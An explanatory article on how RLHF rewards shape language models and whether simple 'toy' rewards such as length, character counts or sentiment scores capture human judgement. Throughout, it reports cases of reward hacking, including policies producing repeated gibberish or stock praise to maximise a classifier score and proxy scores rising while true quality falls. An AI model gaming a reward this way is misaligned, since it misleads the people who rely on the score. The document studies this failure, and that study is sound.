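# Toy Reward Functions in RLHF Research and Whether They Capture Holistic Human Judgement

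## How a reward shapes a language model, and which rewards count as toy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of adjusting a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, so that people prefer its answers. In the standard version, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would pick, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the second network scores highly. In many experiments, researchers keep the reinforcement learning but replace human judgement with a toy reward, which measures one easily computed property of a text, such as its word count, whether it follows a certain format, or whether a program rates it as positive or negative. A person reading the same text weighs many things at once. How much that difference matters depends on how the reward changes the model during training.

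### From prompt to update

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response is called a *policy*. Here the policy is the language model being trained.

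The first set of probabilities comes from training on huge amounts of web text, which produces a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows an untuned 405-billion-parameter Llama model completing the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about state governors, internet gambling law and plant breeding. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good responses to example prompts, token by token. According to Lambert, early recipes used roughly 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

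SFT needs someone to write or select good answers. Reinforcement learning needs only a way of scoring answers that the model itself produces. One round goes like this:

1. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset.
2. The policy generates one or more responses, sampling according to its current probabilities.
3. A reward function, meaning any rule that turns a prompt and a response into a number, scores each response.
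4. An optimiser changes the model's parameters slightly, so that responses scoring above some baseline become more probable and responses scoring below it less so.

The next round starts from the slightly changed policy, and a run may go through thousands of rounds. Only the number in step 3 carries information about what the experimenter wants. Because that number applies to the whole response, a single update can raise the probability of everything in a high-scoring response, including features that did not affect the score. Over many samples, the changes to those unrelated features mostly cancel out, and the policy retains the features that reliably accompany a high score. A response that the policy never samples receives no reward, however good it would have been.

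Two algorithms for step 4 come up again and again. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older one, trains an extra network to predict how much reward is still to come at each point in a response, and uses that prediction as the baseline. It also limits each update: once a token in a good response has become more probable by a set fraction than it was when the policy sampled it, pushing it further gains nothing. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the extra network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another, giving response i the advantage

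A(i) = (r(i) − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. If every response in the group gets the same score, the reward doesn't change the policy in that round. Because of the division, a group whose scores barely differ still produces full-sized advantages. If the reward is a character count, for example, a spread of three characters within a group can move the policy as much as a spread of three hundred.

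### A reward learned from comparisons

In standard RLHF the reward function in step 3 is itself a trained network, the learned reward model. People see two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and pick the one they prefer. The network gives each response a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the scores into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

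The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. An early application of the method to language models was *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). Its labellers chose the best of four responses instead of the better of two, and the formula extends to four by adding terms to the denominator.

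The learned reward model outputs a score that predicts choices but has no natural unit or fixed zero. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe RLHF as a way to avoid designing a complicated reward function by hand, but caution that the learned model is a target for optimisation "rather than an accurate representation of human values".

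### The objective and its optimum

With nothing to restrain it, step 4 would eventually move all the probability to whichever response scores highest. The usual RLHF setup therefore keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charges the policy for moving away from it. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

Here x is a prompt, y a response sampled from the policy π, r the reward and ρ the reference model. E stands for the average over prompts and sampled responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

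KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[log π(y|x) − log ρ(y|x)]

which is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy produces responses that the reference model would rarely have produced. The coefficient β (beta) sets the price of drifting. Ziegler and colleagues applied the charge response by response, subtracting β times the log ratio from each score. A response that has become 100 times as probable as it was under the reference model loses 4.6β, since the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6.

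This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy is a reweighted version of the reference model. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1. Lambert sets out the derivation in full. Maximising J is the same as minimising the average of log π − log ρ − r/β over the policy's own responses. The last two terms combine into −log(ρ · exp(r/β)), and dividing the product inside the logarithm by Z only adds a constant. The average is therefore the KL divergence between the policy and the reweighted reference model, plus a constant. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the reweighted reference model is the optimum.

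Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and a smaller β gives the evidence more weight. Nobody computes the optimum directly for a real model, because there are too many possible responses to list. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one way to approximate the optimum.

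The formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β. Doubling both every reward and β changes nothing, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

To see how the formula behaves, suppose a prompt from a story has only four possible continuations and the reward is a sentiment score, higher for happier text. The reference probabilities and rewards below are invented, and the last three columns give each continuation's rounded probability at the optimum.

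| Continuation | Reference probability | Reward | β = 3 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, mildly positive | 0.60 | 1 | 58% | 21% | 0.3% |
| Coherent, neutral | 0.30 | 0 | 21% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| Gushing, off topic | 0.09 | 3 | 17% | 23% | 2% |
| One happy word repeated | 0.01 | 6 | 5% | 52% | 98% |
| *Average reward* | *0.9* | | *1.4* | *4.0* | *5.9* |

At β = 1, the four weights are 0.60 × e = 1.63, 0.30 × 1 = 0.30, 0.09 × e³ = 1.81, and 0.01 × e⁶ = 4.03. They add up to 7.77, and the fourth weight is 52% of that total.

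The repeated word's probability rises from 1 in 100 to nearly 1. The change is abrupt because β is in an exponent. The repeated word and the mildly positive sentence are equally probable at a β of about 1.22, and the word quickly becomes much more likely as β falls below that. The average reward, which an experimenter would watch during training, climbs from 0.9 to 5.9, so the policy at β = 0.5 is the best by that measure.

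This reward does not measure coherence. When two responses have equal rewards, the formula keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, at every β. The trained model stays coherent only because the reference model made incoherent text improbable, and only while β is large enough for the KL penalty to discourage improbable text. The KL penalty is also the only protection for accuracy, relevance, grammar and any other quality the reward omits, unless that quality happens to come with a high score.

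In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers about style and deliberately relied on the KL term "to encourage coherence and topicality". Without that penalty, a model they tuned with a sentiment classifier as the reward wrote gibberish that scored 99.97% positive. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the purpose it was meant to represent.

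### The limits of the penalty

The penalty gives only crude protection because it depends on how rare a response was under the reference model, not on whether the response is good. It penalizes a rare insight as much as an equally rare piece of nonsense, and it penalizes bad habits that the reference model already has only lightly. In the invented example, putting all the probability on the gushing, off-topic continuation gives a KL divergence of 2.4, against 4.6 for the repeated word. With β at 1, a policy that always gushes scores 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, slightly more than the 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for a policy that always writes the coherent, mildly positive sentence.

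*ARMOR* (2026) traces a loss of performance in its own training runs to a weakness in the usual penalty. The penalty discourages text that the reference model would hardly ever produce, but it doesn't discourage the policy from dropping good alternatives that the reference model did produce. A policy can therefore collapse onto a few shortcut answers with little penalty, as long as the reference model could already produce them.

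Raising β can hurt performance. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tried a much larger coefficient, 0.04, in GRPO training on mathematics. This delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, apparently because the penalty kept the policy too close to its starting point. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes from theory that the effect depends on the starting model. If that model is already capable, the penalty preserves some of the variety in its output but lowers training accuracy somewhat, while for a weak model it may only hinder learning.

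Many recent runs leave the penalty out, and Lambert notes that a lot of the code for training reasoning models now switches it off. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with β at zero, the objective depends only on the expected reward and not on the original model, so abilities acquired earlier can disappear without lowering the score. The optimum then puts all the probability on the top-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, since the objective penalises any probability on the second-best response. They see value in keeping a full spread of outputs, because a model's single most probable output is often poor and the spread can be used to measure how uncertain the model is. They grant that there is a case for producing only the best response, which is arguably all that a person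 who wants a summary needs.

Not all runs without a penalty end in gibberish. Each update works on responses that the policy already gives with some probability, which tends to keep the changes local. Lambert reports a 2026 finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that, among the many policies that solve a new task, this kind of training favours ones that stay close to the original model in KL terms. Stopping a run early presumably helps for the same reason. These effects probably protect less against a toy reward than they do with a maths problem, because a correct solution may lie close to something the model would have written anyway, whereas the text with the highest possible word count or sentiment score almost certainly does not.

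### Where the number comes from

The mathematics is the same whatever produces r, and training software such as Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* accepts either a short Python function or a neural network as the reward. Rewards fall into three kinds: rules in code, classifiers built for another purpose, and models trained on human choices.

A rule in code can count words, look for a keyword or check a layout. The reward a program gives when a response meets a stated condition is usually called a verifier reward, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Such a rule can measure its own property exactly, as a word counter does, so the only risk is that the property is a poor measure of what people wanted.

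A reward can come from a classifier built for another purpose, such as sorting product reviews into positive and negative or filtering offensive language. The classifier's output tracks something a person would recognise, such as cheerfulness, but it was trained on a different kind of text from the text it now scores. The policy can therefore gain reward either by producing more cheerful text or by producing text that the classifier wrongly rates as cheerful, and the score alone doesn't show which has happened.

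A reward model trained on human choices has the advantage of being built for this job, from judgements of the kind of responses the policy produces. In principle, it can learn anything that influenced those judgements, including things nobody could have written down as a rule. But it is still an estimate, and training can exploit its errors too. Lambert calls over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls, unavoidable with a learned reward.

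A reward is a toy if it measures too narrow a thing, and the complexity of the program that computes it matters little. Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment score from a neural network, and they still call it a "complex but somewhat artificial reward". Checking that the final answer to an arithmetic problem is 42 takes one line of code, yet it captures most of what the person asking wanted to know. Both coded rules and borrowed classifiers can therefore be toy rewards, but not every coded rule is one. Whether a reward is a toy also depends on the task. For example, a length limit matters a great deal for a newspaper headline and hardly at all for medical advice.

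### What a person weighs

Holistic judgement, in contrast to a toy reward, is a person's overall verdict on a response, weighing relevance, accuracy, clarity, tone and whatever else matters in context. Ziegler and colleagues found that such verdicts were hard to make when they collected them for summaries. A labeller might be clear about whether a summary was accurate, grammatical or free of repetition, or whether it covered the important topics. Choosing the best of four was harder, because often each fell short somewhere and the labeller had to decide which fault mattered most.

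A person judging a response weighs several qualities against each other, but a reward that measures one property does not. The person's weights depend on the request, so a two-word reply can be perfect for a yes-or-no question and useless to someone asking how to handle a dispute with a landlord. One serious fault, such as an invented fact, can also ruin a response that does everything else well. A word count with a fixed target cannot reproduce either pattern.

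People's holistic judgements differ, however. When members of the Ziegler team each picked the best of four summaries, they agreed with one another 61% of the time, and the hired labellers agreed among themselves 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. A reward could therefore match one careful reader as well as another careful reader does and still disagree with that reader in about four cases in ten. Lambert and colleagues see a further problem in using reinforcement learning to maximise a single function when the desires it is supposed to reflect belong to many people.

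The term "RLHF" often hides much of the difference between a toy reward and a human verdict. Strictly speaking, RLHF requires human feedback. Lambert observes that in casual use the term covers several overlapping approaches, and researchers often apply it to runs with no human feedback. Even the 2019 paper on human preferences includes such a run, in which a mock labeller, a program that stands in for the human, always picks the response that scores higher on a known reward. This is a sensible way to test the training method, because the experimenter knows the true reward and can check how close the policy came to maximising it. Finding out whether people would like the resulting text still requires showing it to them.

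## Why researchers train on rewards they can write down

Reinforcement learning needs a great many scores, and collecting them from people takes time and money. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings. A sentiment classifier, rather than a person, judged which continuation in each pair was more positive. Four continuations make six pairs, so there were 150,000 pairs in total. A person taking 30 seconds over each would have needed 1,250 hours.

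Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, call human feedback on every sample during training "often prohibitive and inefficient" and treat automatic scores as a compromise. They paid their own raters at least $15 an hour. At that rate, labelling the film-review pairs just once would have cost $18,750. Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs and scored the model after every 100 steps. With human judges, each of those checkpoints would have needed a new round of ratings.

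Toy rewards also make debugging easier. When a model isn't improving, the cause may be a mistake anywhere in the training program, and a learned reward model adds another possible cause. If the reward is the number of characters and the responses don't get longer, the program is broken, and researchers can tell without reading the responses.

The third reason, which matters most for research on algorithms, is that the experimenter knows the true reward, as with the mock labeller of Ziegler and colleagues. The experimenter can therefore compare two algorithms on exactly the reward they were meant to maximise. With human feedback, the experimenter could only estimate that reward from a limited number of noisy judgements.

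### A missing minus sign

TRL, short for Transformer Reinforcement Learning, is an open-source library from Hugging Face, and many people meet reinforcement learning for language models through its examples. In version 0.14.0, Hugging Face opened the GRPO documentation with a script that trains a model of half a billion parameters on Reddit posts. The dataset comes with a summary of each post, which the script ignores. The reward depends only on length. A comment above the function describes it as one that "rewards completions that are close to 20 characters", but the code returns

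abs(20 − length)

which is the distance from 20 characters. The further a response is from the target, the more it earns.

| Length in characters | Reward in version 0.14.0 | Reward with the minus sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −20 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | −20 |
| 220 | 200 | −200 |

A response of exactly 20 characters gets the lowest possible score. Shorter responses can score at most 20 points, for an empty response, while the score for longer ones keeps rising with length up to the maximum, by default 256 tokens. Replies to a Reddit post are nearly always longer than 20 characters before training, so training would push them towards that maximum.

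In the forum thread *Help understanding GRPO quick start in docs*, a user pointed out that the reward grows without bound as responses get longer and asked what they were missing. Another user had noticed the same thing and raised an issue. By the time version 0.16.1 was the latest release, Hugging Face had added the minus sign to the development version of the page.

During training, this error would have looked like success, because the average reward would have climbed steadily. The average response length, which the library logs separately, would have revealed it. The episode shows why people like rewards of this kind. The whole reward fits on one line, and a stranger found the fault by reading it, which isn't possible when a learned reward model has come to favour the wrong thing.

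Even a one-line reward is easy to describe wrongly. Hugging Face's *Implementing GRPO in TRL*, a course page for beginners, calls length one of the easiest rewards to implement. It says its function rewards longer responses, but the code rewards responses close to a target length of 20. The explanation below the code gives the target as 20 tokens, although Python's length function counts characters when it receives plain text, which would make the target three or four English words instead of about fifteen.

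### From unique letters to correct answers

By version 0.22.1, Hugging Face had replaced the length reward in the opening script with one for "more unique letters", which it labelled a "dummy reward function for demonstration purposes". The code counts all distinct characters, including spaces, digits and punctuation, and treats capital and small letters as different. "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" scores 28 points: 26 for the alphabet, one for the capital T and one for the space. Adding the ten digits would score ten more. The default KL coefficient had also dropped, from 0.04 in version 0.14.0 to zero, so the unchanged script would apply no penalty for drifting from the model's original way of writing.

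This is obviously not a goal worth pursuing, which is arguably an advantage in a demonstration. Oumi (2025), which makes another training library, is just as open about its length rewards. In a source code comment, it calls them "toy" functions for experimentation and demonstration and says most users should expect to write their own.

By the time version 1.6.0 was the latest stable release, Hugging Face had changed the documentation's opening example again. The new example trains the model on DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems, and rewards correct answers. This reward is much less of a toy than the two rewards it replaced. The *RLOO Trainer* page, which covers a related algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others, opens the same way.

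The unique-character reward is still used further down the RLOO page, in an example that trains a 72-billion-parameter model on five machines, four to update the model and one to generate text. Anyone following that example needs to know whether the machines are working together, and almost any reward that varies between responses is enough to test that.

### A sentiment score as the true reward

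Rafailov and colleagues had a more ambitious use for a toy reward. They had invented an algorithm, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and wanted to show that it maximised the standard RLHF objective better than PPO did. DPO starts from the optimal policy for that objective, the reference model ρ reweighted by exp(reward/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

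Z is hopeless to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · log(π(A|x) / ρ(A|x)) − β · log(π(B|x) / ρ(B|x)) )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The formula contains only the policy and the reference model, so DPO can train the policy directly on recorded choices, adjusting it until the formula gives those choices high probability. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training.

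In theory, DPO and PPO have the same optimum. The experiment tested which one gets closer to it in practice, which required knowing the true reward. The policy was GPT-2 large, a 2019 model, after supervised fine-tuning on IMDb film reviews. Its task was to write a positive continuation of a review given the first two to eight tokens. A publicly available sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the preferred continuation in each of the 150,000 pairs was the one it rated more positive.

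DPO learned directly from these pairs. One version of PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs, and two others received the classifier's score. The experimenters varied how far each method could move from the reference model, then plotted each checkpoint's average true reward against its KL divergence. Almost any method can raise the sentiment score by moving further from the reference model, so the better method is the one that gets more reward at the same KL divergence.

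DPO got the highest reward at every level of KL, even against PPO with direct access to the classifier. Because that version of PPO used the true reward, its shortfall can't be due to reward-model errors and must come from the optimisation, whether in the algorithm, the code or the settings. An experiment with human feedback could not rule out reward-model errors in this way.

Rafailov and colleagues started with smaller default models but replaced them because the text was poor and the rewards were "somewhat inaccurate". Within the experiment, the classifier's scores are the "ground-truth reward", so they are correct by definition. Calling them inaccurate makes sense only if someone had read the continuations and disagreed with the scores. A human opinion therefore decided which toy reward would count as true, although the results on this task consist entirely of rewards and KL divergences.

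The experimenters tested whether people liked DPO's output on a different task, summarising Reddit posts, where the training data were real human choices. Human volunteers preferred DPO's summary to PPO's 58% of the time, based on 272 responses. The sentiment test also favoured DPO, but the margin here is modest, with a sampling error of about six percentage points either way. The result also depended on the judge. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when told to favour concise summaries, but only 47% when asked simply which summary covered the important points better.

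### When people rate the same kind of text

Ramamurthy and colleagues used reviews from the same website and did ask people about the results. They gave the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, up to 64 tokens of a review and had it write the next 48. A small sentiment classifier provided the reward. They tested PPO and their own variant, NLPO, which stops the model from choosing tokens that are unlikely under a recent copy of the policy.

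The measure of fluency was perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. The measure of variety was the share of two-word sequences that were distinct. Three people then rated each of 100 continuations per method for sentiment and coherence.

| Source of the continuation | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Sentiment, rated by people | Coherence, rated by people |
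|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before tuning | 0.49 | 32.2 | 29% | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on positive reviews | 0.54 | 35.5 | 31% | 3.43 | 3.51 |
| PPO with the KL penalty | 0.60 | 33.8 | 28% | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| PPO without the penalty | 0.84 | 41.9 | 20% | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| The original human review | – | – | – | 3.01 | 4.13 |

The classifier measured sentiment reasonably well. Its scores ranked the four models in the same order as people's sentiment ratings, and when removing the KL penalty raised the scores sharply, the human ratings rose too. But coherence fell, and nothing in the reward prevented that. Without the penalty, the model learned to produce stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of what the review was about.

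The last row shows that people found the original reviews by far the most coherent but no more positive than the untuned model's output, which is unsurprising because many of the reviews were negative. A policy that wrote exactly like the human reviewers would do badly on this reward.

Small differences in the scores are harder to interpret. The classifier scored PPO with the penalty at 0.60 and supervised fine-tuning at 0.54. Human raters also scored PPO slightly higher for sentiment, but that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.59), as could the gap between PPO and NLPO. The raters agreed only weakly with one another (0.12 to 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the study may have been too noisy to detect a small real difference.

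A similar doubt applies to a result about data. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,000 labelled reviews, used it as the reward for PPO, and reached a sentiment score of 0.60. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 positive reviews reached 0.54. They conclude that labels for a reward can be a better use of a budget than examples to imitate. That may be right, but the final score came from a classifier of the same kind, trained on the full set of labels. PPO therefore optimised something very close to the test metric, while supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate positive reviews.

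### Separating the true reward from the training reward

Some problems cannot appear when the policy trains on the true reward. In the DPO experiment, PPO with direct access to the classifier could not raise its training score while the true score fell, because the two scores were the same. When a reward model is trained on human feedback, the two scores differ, and the difference grows as the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

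Gao, Schulman and Hilton built this gap into the experiments in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human choices, as the "gold" standard. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

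The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score's change with two simple curves:

best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

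Drawing these curves with human judges would have meant collecting ratings at every point, for every size of proxy. Using the gold model instead made the experiment practical. The gold model is a much richer standard than a sentiment score because it was trained on people's overall choices, but it is still a neural network standing in for a person. The experiment shows that a policy can overfit an imperfect copy of a standard, and how the damage grows. It is less certain where the peak would fall for human readers, since the gold model has faults of its own and a proxy trained on its labels may inherit some of them.

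Label noise matters too. The classifier in the DPO sentiment test was perfectly consistent, whereas the labellers hired by Ziegler and colleagues often disagreed with one another. Dubois and colleagues saw the effect of such noise in AlpacaFarm, their 2023 simulator that replaces human labellers with prompted language models. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied consistent labels, training did not reproduce the rise and fall they saw with human data. It did when they used a mixture of simulated labellers and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A perfectly consistent labeller may therefore make a training method look safer than it would be with people.

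### Whether the rankings carry over

Researchers who use toy rewards are usually counting on the algorithm that performs best on the toy reward to also perform best on the real task. The evidence for this is mixed.

AlpacaFarm provides the best case for replacing human feedback with a simulated reward. Dubois and colleagues trained a range of methods in the simulator, trained the same methods again on real human preferences, and had people judge the second set. The methods ranked almost identically in both settings, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the simulated labellers were large language models choosing the better overall answer to an instruction, so they were imitating holistic judgement. The result provides little evidence about rewards such as a word count or a sentiment score.

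Ramamurthy and colleagues compared automatic and human rankings on five tasks, including summarising news and describing tables. The two mostly agreed when the text was reasonably natural. The automatic measures favoured adding PPO after supervised fine-tuning on all five tasks, but people preferred the model without PPO on two of them. They suggest PPO may have been exploiting the measures in ways that only human readers noticed. On one task, writing a sentence that uses a given set of words, they also trained a model with a reward learned from human choices instead of an automatic overlap score. People preferred its sentences in 682 comparisons and those of the overlap-trained model in 587 (54% to 46%).

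DPO's lead over PPO in the sentiment test did not hold up on other tasks. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu and colleagues found that a carefully tuned PPO beat DPO on every dialogue and programming task they tried. Ivison and colleagues also found PPO ahead in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), by up to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains.

Better tuning of PPO explains part of the reversal. The IMDb task was probably also unusually favourable to DPO. The pairs came from the same model that DPO then trained, the labels were free of noise, and 150,000 pairs covered a narrow task densely. DPO trains only on the responses in its dataset, and Xu and colleagues argue that it can end up favouring responses unlike any of them. PPO keeps generating new responses and getting scores for them. This should help more when good responses are rare and varied,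 as they are in programming, than when a few positive words about a film are enough for a high score.

The original plot still supports the claim that DPO optimises the objective it was designed for, and that on this task, with these settings, it got more reward per unit of KL than PPO did. Toy rewards are good evidence for claims like this, including small practical ones. For instance, Ramamurthy and colleagues found that PPO wrote more fluently when tokens early in a response received much less credit for the final score than later ones. Giving every token full credit left sentiment about the same but raised perplexity from about 33 to 41. The claim that people will prefer one method's output needs a separate argument, because the toy reward leaves out most of what they would be judging.

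An experiment with a toy reward can also leave out the factor that matters most in practice, which is the quality of the preference data. Ivison and colleagues found that better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 percentage points, several times what they gained by choosing PPO over DPO. An experiment can't detect this effect if a classifier labels every pair perfectly, because it then has no bad data to compare against.

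## Sentiment scores as the reward

A sentiment classifier takes a text and outputs p, its estimate of the probability that the text is positive. To use it as a reward, an experimenter has to turn p into a score, and the choice of score makes a big difference. In their 2019 experiment with a mock labeller, Ziegler and colleagues used the log-odds,

r = log(p / (1 − p))

which is zero when the classifier is undecided and has no upper limit. A text rated 90% positive scores 2.2, one rated 99% scores 4.6, and one rated 99.97% scores about 8. Few readers could say that the last text was happier than the second, but the gap between their scores is larger than the gap between an undecided text and one rated 90%.

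At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies each text's original probability by exp(r), which here equals the odds, p/(1 − p). The multipliers for these three texts are 9, 99 and about 3,300. If the reward were p itself, all three would lie between 2.4 and 2.8. A log-odds reward therefore pushes the policy hard towards text that the classifier scores very close to 1.

Some recent experiments still use a classifier in place of a person. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) rescales p to the range −1 to 1, adds random noise to imitate a human labeller's choices, and counts any score above zero as an acceptable response. Its prompts come from negative film reviews, so a continuation that matched the reviewer's opinion would usually count as unacceptable.

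The sentiment score doesn't depend on what the prompt was for, whether the plot makes sense or whether any statement is true. Ziegler and colleagues gave their classifier the prompt and continuation as one text, but a grim prompt mostly lowers the scores of all its continuations together, and training on reviews doesn't require a classifier to judge whether one passage follows from another. The score also doesn't measure variety across outputs because the classifier scores one text at a time, so a policy that answered every prompt with the same cheerful sentence could get a high score every time.

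### An Amazon classifier and book excerpts

Ziegler and colleagues trained their classifier, a small six-layer network, on Amazon reviews. The policy was GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning on BookCorpus. It received 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24, roughly a sentence or two.

They wanted to know how many human choices it would take to learn a reward of this complexity. Training against a reward model learned from 20,000 to 60,000 of the mock labeller's picks, each from four continuations, raised the classifier score nearly as much as training on the classifier directly. The result comes from five runs of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, with the KL divergence held near 8 nats (the unit for KL with natural logarithms). Early in training, the learned reward model sometimes led to faster progress than the classifier it was imitating.

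Knowing the true reward also let them estimate how far PPO fell short of the optimal policy. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them using the formula for the optimal policy. After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate works only close to the reference model, because reweighting can't add texts missing from the sample. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the texts that matter to the estimate appear roughly once in e¹⁰, or 22,000, samples.

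The experiment shows that the method can learn and maximise a known score, but the run without the KL penalty shows that gibberish can score highly. The paper prints two continuations from that run for each of three excerpts, one of them about an aircraft that exploded, and all six are the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for entropy, which rewards unpredictable output. That policy shuffled adverbs around the phrase "Love this ride", which reads more like a customer review than a novel. Both policies averaged a score of about +8.

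### When people chose the happier continuation

In the second part of the experiment, hired labellers replaced the mock labeller. For each excerpt, they chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices and used it to train a policy. They then compared this policy with the one trained on the Amazon classifier, using 1,024 new excerpts. Three labellers judged each comparison, and the majority preferred the human-trained policy in 77% of cases.

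| Comparison | First policy preferred | Second policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 human choices against no tuning | 88% | 12% |
| 5,000 human choices against the Amazon classifier | 77% | 23% |
| 5,000 human choices against 20,000 human choices | 48% | 52% |

The 5,000 choices were noisy as well as few. Two labellers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. With 1,024 excerpts, the sampling error on the 77% is little more than one percentage point. Ziegler and colleagues left out error bars because they couldn't estimate a larger source of uncertainty, the variation between training runs, but that variation is probably too small to explain a gap this wide.

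The most obvious of several possible reasons for the gap is that reviews differ from fiction, and the printed samples support this. In one excerpt, two characters discuss a local politician, and the classifier-trained policy continues with "I love that story. You should read it again." Another excerpt ends with a woman rising calmly to face a man in a hall, and the policy's continuation begins "I love this. I love this whole room." Phrases like these are strong evidence of a happy customer in a product review but are merely odd in a novel.

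The classifier's score also measures certainty, while the labellers were comparing degrees of happiness. Stock phrases of approval may earn more reward than a tender scene with some sadness in it because they are easier to classify. The samples are too few to show how much this mattered, but in one of the classifier-trained policy's nine continuations a boy reports a kidnapping, which few people would choose as a happy continuation.

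Labellers may also have judged how well the text fitted the story, although their instructions didn't mention coherence. They were told to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator and the mood implied by events, which is hard to do when a continuation ignores the scene. They had also studied about 50 examples labelled by members of the research team, and may have picked up preferences from these that weren't in the instructions.

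The human-trained policy had an advantage because the judges came from the same workforce whose choices had trained it. Ziegler and colleagues warn that such a test shows only that training fitted the labellers' judgements, which may not reflect what matters. Scoring the outputs with the Amazon classifier instead would presumably have favoured the policy trained on that classifier's score.

The 77% is therefore weak evidence about holistic judgement. The labellers were answering a narrow question about mood, so their reward model was also a kind of sentiment score. Much of its advantage probably came from being built from the right kind of text.

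The human-trained policy's continuations were also narrow. Seven of the nine printed contain a smile, compared with two of the nine from the classifier-trained policy and none from the untuned model. The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect if smiling is a reliable way to make a character look happy within 24 tokens.

Even the human-feedback reward included a toy rule, which gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, regardless of how a person would have judged it. The reward model's scores on the untuned model's text had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the fixed score was one standard deviation below average.

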